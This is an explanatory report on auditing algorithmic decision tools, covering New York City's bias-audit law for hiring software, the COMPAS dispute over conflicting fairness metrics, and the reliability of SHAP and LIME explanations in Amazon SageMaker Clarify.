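The audit also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. Under the 1978 guidelines, a low ratio leads to the question of whether the test is related to the job. New York adopted the ratio without that question, so the hospital's random software would get excellent numbers in an audit. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, or report error rates, such as how often a tool rejects people who would have done the job well. An auditor can calculate those rates only by finding out how people would have performed.

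Using the median can also hide a disparity. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have 500 people above the median score, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, of whom 80 come from one group and 20 from the other. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.25, and the auditor doesn't have to report it.

Much of the rest is up to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. An auditor can exclude certain periods from the data, as long as the summary discloses the choice.

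Vendors have since built software to automate the audits the law requires. One example is ITACA_144, from the auditing company Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe it as a cut-down version of the company's broader audit, tailored to the law's minimum tests. They want future laws to address the limits of New York's.

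### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an auditor who checked only sex would have missed them. This doesn't prove fairness gerrymandering, because a tool could be failing on race alone.

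Auditors may use "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator in Python, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the hiring tool treats different groups. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Audits that used real data had problems too, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different cut-offs. The audits of HireVue's software that JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted seemed to share some results. A job applicant at one of these companies can't tell how much of the published audit describes that company's own hiring.

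Missing information about race and sex was the most widespread problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants known to be Black, the most-selected group also has a selection rate of 50%, and another 100 applicants didn't state their race. The published ratio would be 1.0. If all the unknown applicants were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate would be 100/300 and the ratio 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which they describe as a worst case. Assuming that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else reduced the figure to 28%.

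Some vendors and auditors made confident claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor awarded a "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find any published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The audits nobody can find

Most employers publish no audit or notice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

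The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one may need an audit. Since employers make this judgement privately, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

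The audits that did appear had remarkably good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) below 0.8. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, which doesn't quite match. The gap between these results and Gerchick and colleagues' 53% is smaller than it seems, because they counted audits with at least one low ratio, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Their collection was also larger and later.

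Wright and colleagues suspect that employers hide bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results because a fine from the city could cost less than a discrimination lawsuit in which the published audit is evidence. If they often do so, the average published ratio makes hiring tools look fairer than they are.

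### The Comptroller's audit

Enforcement might have corrected some of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were presumably among the more compliant.

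The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, especially since most applicants wouldn't know that a tool had scored them.

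The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, carries out these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) The city promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more use of its own technical experts. But it declined to research why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It therefore refused much of what it would need to do to find employers that publish nothing.

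### The case for the ratio

There is still a good case for calculating impact ratios. They are easy to calculate because an employer needs only its decisions and the applicants' groups. It doesn't have to wait a year to see who turned out to be a good employee, or guess how the people it rejected would have performed. Anyone can check the arithmetic. A very low ratio based on many applicants is a good reason to investigate, and investigators can then examine job performance, cut-offs and alternatives. Many medical screening tests are also crude but useful, as long as a doctor follows up the positive results.

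Publishing the audits is also useful. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits from 11 auditors only because the law prescribed a common formula and made the results public. Most commercial AI evaluations offer nothing similar. But the audit results are less comparable than they should be. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the selection rate of the most-selected group, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

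Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they think it is most likely to help by making employers stop and discuss what their tools do. They have a little evidence for this, since one company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs based in New York City. It is hard to know whether that company's applicants are better off, because human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

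The case for the ratio depends on someone following up a bad result, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws create a central public archive of audits, require ratios at the cut-offs employers use, and show how much missing data could change the results. So far, New York has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026). According to Cunningham and Witt, employers in Connecticut will have to tell people about automated hiring tools from October 2027, but testing for bias will be voluntary, and courts may consider the tests as evidence when someone alleges discrimination.

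## COMPAS: why fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once

The impact ratio uses only decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were right. Many other fairness metrics compare a tool's predictions with what happened afterwards. The best-known dispute about them concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, denied this, citing a different metric. Each side had measured a real property of the tool, but researchers soon proved that, given the reoffending rates in the data, only a perfect predictor could have satisfied both metrics.

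### What each side measured

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Most defendants there answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and COMPAS turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. The county uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then searched criminal records to see who had reoffended within two years. It treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

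| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the white rate. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk, and it was higher for white defendants. COMPAS therefore lacked error-rate balance, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines as both rates being the same in every group.

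Northpointe looked at the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended. This share was similar for Black and white defendants, so COMPAS came close to predictive parity, which requires it to be equal across groups. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

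A judge who sees a score of 8 wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, and if the scores are calibrated, that likelihood is the same whatever the person's race. But a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway, which in Broward County depended heavily on race. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica similarly argued that the company had taken the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things "look very different" to the people it had wrongly classified.

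Neither side could observe reoffending directly. ProPublica counted new offences that led to a jail booking, so a person who reoffended without being caught counts as a false positive if COMPAS had rated them higher risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also assembled its two-year sample incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this error changes the positive predictive value but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

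### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova showed that an identity relates a group's positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and base rate (p). The base rate is the share of the group that actually has the predicted outcome.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags all of them except the false negatives:

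true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

The other (1 − p)N people won't reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags some of them:

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR

PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, so the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two expressions into that ratio and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people, so it holds however the predictions are made, even if they are a judge's hunches. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates can be equal only if p/(1 − p) is also equal.

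Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, with 1,000 people in each. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, and 200 of them are false positives. The false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. In group B the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders, along with 160 of the 600 people who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 160/600, or 26.7%.

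An engineer could remove this gap by making the tool flag 240 non-reoffenders in group B, which raises the false positive rate there to 40%. But then only half of the people it flags in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, so the tool no longer satisfies predictive parity. The change also wrongly flags 80 more people in group B without making anyone in group A better off.

In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once COMPAS had predictive parity. The base rates explain only part of it. With the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white ones, the identity gives a false positive rate of about 38% for Black defendants, 15 points above the white rate. The actual gap was 21 points. Most of the difference arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders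 than of white ones, and flagged more non-reoffenders along with them.

The identity also shows why the mistake in ProPublica's data mattered more for Northpointe's metric. If the error rates stay the same and the overall base rate drops to 36.2%, the PPV for all defendants, which is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, falls from 61% to about 52%. The PPV could still be equal for both races.

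### The theorem and its exceptions

COMPAS produces scores, and a yes-or-no prediction appears only when someone picks a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, treating them as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in a group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be positives.
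- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out to be positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out to be negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives. Under the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

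p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If x is less than 1, then y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side is too, which means the base rates are equal. If x is 1, then y is 0 and prediction is perfect.

Neither exception helps much. Almost nothing about human behaviour is perfectly predictable. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it, and a tool could meet them by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless to a judge.

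The result applies to scores from people as well as software, and versions of it are older than machine learning. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, mention researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions couldn't all be satisfied at once.

Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Using a separate cut-off for each group can equalise an error rate, but then two people with the same risk may get different decisions.

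### Picking the metric that passes

IBM's watsonx.governance offers differences in false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates alongside one another. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the equivalent for negative predictions. The tool in the worked example would produce these results:

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap |
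|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% | 13.3 points |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| False omission rate | 40% | 26.7% | 13.3 points |
| Overall error rate | 40% | 32% | 8 points |

If not being flagged counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 0.83, so the tool also passes the four-fifths threshold. A company could publish the two zeros and the 0.83, while a critic could publish the two gaps of 13.3 points, and all of these numbers would be correct. With unequal base rates and imperfect predictions, a dashboard like this has to show a gap somewhere, so a gap or a zero is weak evidence of how well the tool was built.

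Some toolkits make the choice explicit. In the web version of Aequitas, the user selects the metrics and enters a tolerance, and the software reports whether each group passes (Lenders and Calders, 2023, *Users’ Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*). With a tolerance of 80%, the example tool would pass on false discovery and fail on false positives. Aequitas also offers a "fairness tree", a flowchart that helps users choose metrics through questions such as whether the decision punishes or assists people. This is better than an unexplained list because it makes users think about who gets hurt, though the company being tested may well be the one answering the questions.

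*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways to abuse this freedom. A developer can keep one metric and try different groupings of people until the result looks good. This is a form of p-hacking, which means running many statistical tests and reporting the one that worked, and the standard protections against p-hacking help. The developer can also try different metrics until one passes, which the paper treats as a misuse specific to fairness metrics. One safeguard is to have the developer name the metric and the tolerance before seeing any results, or to let someone else choose them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it also matters whether rates are compared by difference or by ratio. False positive rates of 3% and 1% differ by only two percentage points, but the first is three times the second.

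Which error matters depends on what happens to people after the prediction, so it can't be calculated from the table. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives longer sentences to people above a risk cut-off. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added a year, then based on ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who weren't going to reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than their white counterparts. If a high score instead brought extra support, as it is meant to with some risk tools, the false negatives would lose out, even though the predictions and metrics could be identical.

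### Getting close enough

The theorems concern exact equality between groups, but few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rates were 20% for one group and 21% for another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed PPV, FPR and FNR to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations of rates that met this looser standard on all three metrics when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20.

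A change to the worked example shows how this is possible. The base rates stay at 50% and 40%, but the PPV is now 62.5% in group A and 57.5% in group B, and the FNR is 42.5% in group A and 37.5% in group B. The identity then gives false positive rates of 34.5% and 30.8%. The tool now has three gaps of five points or less instead of one gap of 13.3 points, so it passes.

Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans. For 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a way of grouping people, they checked whether a tool could select a list of people while keeping all three metrics close across groups. This was possible for at least some list lengths in all but three cases. In one of the failures, the base rates were 10.7% for male students and 4.3% for female students. The gap is only 6.4 percentage points, but solutions are scarcer when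 base rates are far from 50%. Finer groupings, such as race and sex combined, tend to widen the gaps between base rates and leave fewer solutions.

This is good evidence that the impossibility theorem is a poor reason to check only one metric, but weaker evidence that a company can build a fair tool. The search used people's actual outcomes to decide who went on the list, and no real tool has those outcomes when it makes a prediction. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that suitable models exist, and that finding one is a separate problem.

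Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. There is no contradiction, because five points is a fairly generous tolerance. Among 100,000 people who would never reoffend, a five-point gap in false positive rates means 5,000 more people with a false label. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 position paper, argues that inconsistent metrics need not hold up work on responsible AI, and that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That seems right for moderate gaps in base rates, provided somebody has decided how much inequality is tolerable and can defend the number.

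### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue more radically in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal error rates are a bad goal, so little is lost when other metrics conflict with it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so courts detain anyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. More Black defendants therefore have estimated risks above the cut-off, including many who would not have reoffended, and their false positive rate is higher even though the court holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality,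 because error rates include people far from the cut-off, while discrimination depends on how a court treats people near it.

To equalise the false positive rates with the smallest overall loss, the court would need to detain Black defendants above a risk of about 31% and white defendants above about 17%. (The 2018 paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but only this order fits its argument.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups. More low-risk white defendants would go to jail, and since most violent crime happens between people of the same race, Black communities would bear most of the harm from the extra releases.

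A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors pursuing more low-level drug cases against Black people, who are then released before trial because their risk of violence is low. In the worked example, suppose police arrest another 250 people from group A, none of whom will reoffend, and the tool correctly rates them all low risk. There are still 200 false positives, but now among 750 non-reoffenders, so the rate drops from 40% to 26.7%, the same as in group B. The base rate also drops to 40%, and every gap in the table closes. The 200 people wrongly rated high risk are still rated high risk, and another 250 people have been arrested needlessly.

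Making predictions worse can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. The two races' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing. At that point, the scores ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76% before the blurring.

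Northpointe's argument isn't much stronger, because calibration can also hide discrimination. A bank could judge applicants only by their postcode and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores will be calibrated by race. But if most Black applicants live in areas with high default rates, the bank could still refuse nearly all of them, including many who would have repaid.

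These are strong arguments against using a fairness metric as a target, but Corbett-Davies and Goel's alternative depends on good risk estimates, which they admit are hard to get. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that accurately predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes. Arrests for violence are probably less distorted. A single cut-off also makes sense only if mistakes harm everyone about equally, and a month in jail may harm a single parent with an insecure job far more than it harms someone with savings.

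### Deciding whom errors may harm

Other writers think the conflict is useful because it forces a choice that people would otherwise avoid. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes this choice as a social judgement about which harm matters more, and argues that metrics can't replace that judgement. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) similarly argues that the statistical criteria don't specify whose errors matter or how harm grows with mistakes. It adds that people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier, so a full account has to include the incentives it creates.

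*Measuring the right thing* (2025) shows one way to choose between fairness metrics, based on the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. In lending, a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay. Simulations suggest that this is by far the worst of the four outcomes for a borrower, so the paper recommends checking how those loans are distributed between groups. One can dispute the simulations or the philosophy, but a regulator can examine this reasoning, which isn't possible when a company reports only a passing metric.

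Reporting every available metric would not remove the need for such an argument. Smola and Smola prove that a model can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, some other average will differ too. Their definition of a violation is very broad and includes differences that wouldn't bother anyone. They also show that well-chosen criteria shrink the largest difference that could remain, so a longer checklist has some value, although it can't certify that a model is fair.

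Another response is to make the base rates more equal. Bell and colleagues and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommend tackling the social causes of the differences. Eliminating those differences would remove the mathematical conflict, but that is a job for governments and will take much longer than a software release. Editing the data is quicker but less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to make the base rates equal. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants.

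### What a gap can tell an investigator

For someone worried about harm from decisions, a fairness metric is most useful when it counts who is affected by a particular mistake. ProPublica counted 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk but who did not reoffend. These counts are worth knowing whatever the cause of the difference, and an impact ratio would not have shown them. To find the cause, an investigator needs the base rates, the cut-off, the quality of the outcome data and some idea of how much harm each mistake does. A dashboard that shows only the gaps leaves out most of this.

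Sometimes a metric also reveals a fixable fault. While the public argued about race, the Broward County data showed that COMPAS was badly calibrated by sex. Among defendants labeled high-risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court using one cut-off for both would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. Northpointe also sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County was not using it.

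## SHAP and LIME in Amazon SageMaker Clarify: how far explanations can be trusted

Fairness metrics compare groups, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the model rejected them in particular. Many toolkits offer post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces to account for a trained model's output. These are often feature attributions for each input, and two of the most popular methods for calculating them are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). IBM's watsonx.governance offers both, while Amazon chose SHAP for SageMaker Clarify, its toolkit for AWS cloud customers.

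### What Clarify offered

According to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, a customer supplies a dataset and a settings file. Clarify starts a temporary copy of the customer's model, sends it the data, collects the predictions, calculates the results and shuts the copy down. The customer gets a file of numbers and a visual report.

Clarify can calculate bias metrics, including the impact ratio, for the training data and the model's predictions. It can also calculate SHAP values for tables, text and images, and draw partial dependence plots, which show how the predicted outcome changes as one input varies. Customers can get explanations while a model is in use and monitor whether its attributions drift from a baseline.

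AWS's *Model Explainability* lists auditing, meeting regulatory requirements, building trust in a model and debugging it among the suggested uses for explanations. An explanation might show, for example, why a model rejected a loan applicant. AWS also says that customers can give Clarify's reports to compliance teams and outside regulators. These uses require different levels of reliability. A developer who gets a misleading explanation can run more tests, but a regulator who gets one in a report may have no access to the model. Kaye and Dixon note that some of the governance tools that public bodies publish are also meant to explain AI outputs.

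AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can keep using it, and AWS will maintain its security and availability but doesn't plan to add features. AWS gives no reason beyond "careful consideration".

AWS still recommends SHAP, telling customers to install the free SHAP library, which it calls "the same engine" that Clarify uses. For the bias metrics, it recommends writing the calculations in Python, since the formulas are "standardized arithmetic", and it provides free example code for monitoring models. For language models, the suggested replacements include Amazon Bedrock Evaluations, which scores model outputs, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filters harmful content while an application is running. AWS warns that Bedrock Evaluations can't replace Clarify's bias detection or explanations for conventional models.

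A company that follows this advice should get much the same explanations as before, but its own staff would do more of the work. Whether those explanations deserve trust depends on how the methods work.

### How LIME works

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that is accurate only near the prediction it explains. Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 80 to an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000. LIME then takes four steps:

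1. It creates a large number of imaginary applicants by changing her income and debts.
2. It sends each imaginary applicant to the bank's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to imaginary applicants who resemble her.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a linear equation:

score ≈ a + b × income + c × debts

The coefficients b and c are the explanation. If b is large and positive, higher income seems to raise the score of people like her. LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of the bank's model, so it works with almost any kind of model.

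The result depends on which imaginary applicants count as similar. Suppose the bank's model gives 80 to everyone who earns at least $30,000 and 20 to everyone else. If LIME uses only incomes within $5,000 of hers, every score is 80 and the coefficient for income is zero. If it uses incomes within $20,000, some imaginary applicants fall below the threshold and income looks important. Both results describe the model reasonably well over the range they cover. But the applicant can't learn from either that she would lose her good score if her income fell by more than $10,000, which might be what she most wants to know.

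### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the formula for the credit that input i receives:

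credit(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this person's values and the rest are unknown. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i becomes known too. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over every order in which the inputs could become known. With two inputs, each becomes known first in half of the orders.

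The number of sets doubles with each input added. A computer can easily handle the 128 sets for seven inputs, but 20 inputs have more than a million, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of the sets. KernelSHAP, a common version, does this by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does.

Sampling adds some error, but deciding what "unknown" means is a harder problem. Suppose a town has two postcodes with equal populations. Everyone in the north is white and everyone in the south is Black, so postcode and race are perfectly correlated. A bank's model ignores race and gives 80 to people in the north and 20 to people in the south, for an average of 50. An applicant from the north therefore scores 30 points above average.

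Interventional SHAP fills in unknown inputs from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. For a white applicant whose postcode is unknown, it averages over both postcodes and gets 50, even though all white people live in the north. Conditional SHAP fills in unknown inputs from people who share the known ones, so it uses only the northern postcode and gets 80.

| | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
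|---|---|---|
| Average with neither input known | 50 | 50 |
| Average with only postcode known | 80 | 80 |
| Average with only race known | 50 | 80 |
| Score with both known | 80 | 80 |
| Credit to postcode | ½ × 30 + ½ × 30 = 30 | ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 |
| Credit to race | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 |

Both versions are computed correctly. Interventional SHAP shows which inputs the model uses, and conditional SHAP shows which inputs carry information about the score. A developer deciding whether to delete the race column would want the interventional version, while a sociologist studying who gets credit might prefer the conditional one.

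Either attribution could mislead a compliance officer. Every white applicant gets 80 and every Black applicant gets 20, so if the bank lends to people who score above 50, the impact ratio is zero. Yet an attribution of 0 for race looks like evidence that the bank doesn't discriminate, and an attribution of 15 wrongly suggests that the model uses race directly. A simple fairness metric such as the impact ratio would reveal the disparity much more clearly than either attribution.

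The explanation also depends on the baseline, which AWS describes as typically an uninformative or average example. If the baseline were instead another applicant from the north, there would be no difference to explain, and SHAP would attribute nothing to postcode. If it were someone from the south, interventional SHAP would attribute 60 to postcode.

### Explanations that survive a broken model

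An explanation of a model should change if the model changes drastically. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier.

In one test, the researchers replaced the values a neural network had learned with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network learned nothing general about what the images show, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

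Two methods passed both tests: plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. This helps explain why a bad saliency map can be so convincing. It highlights the bird in a picture of a bird, and people assume the network relied on the bird.

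Results for two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A person checking by eye could easily have missed the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the model randomisation test depend on the images used. The researchers built new tasks from images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed this modified check. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but doesn't prove that it is useless everywhere.

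Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP, but a company that uses SHAP to explain an image classifier could run the same check fairly easily by randomizing the model's weights and seeing whether the explanations change.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one.

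Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs, such as age and number of prior crimes, to predict the risk labels COMPAS gives defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Sampling error in SHAP can't explain this, because with so few inputs the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values.

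Agreement was even lower for a model that sorted news articles by topic. When the researchers compared the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of them in the same position. For images, though, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when the inputs were large segments of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Some disagreement is also harmless. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares a prediction with an average prediction, so both can be right and still rank the inputs differently. But people usually want one explanation, so they need some way to choose.

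In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought a KernelSHAP explanation disagreed with the other one, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because explanations are most valuable when the model is doing something nobody expected, and a data scientist who rejects a surprising explanation may miss a fault in the model.

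The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations at work. The figure covers only the 14 participants who had reported such disagreements, so it represents 12 people. The finding is plausible, but the percentage makes it look more precise than it is.

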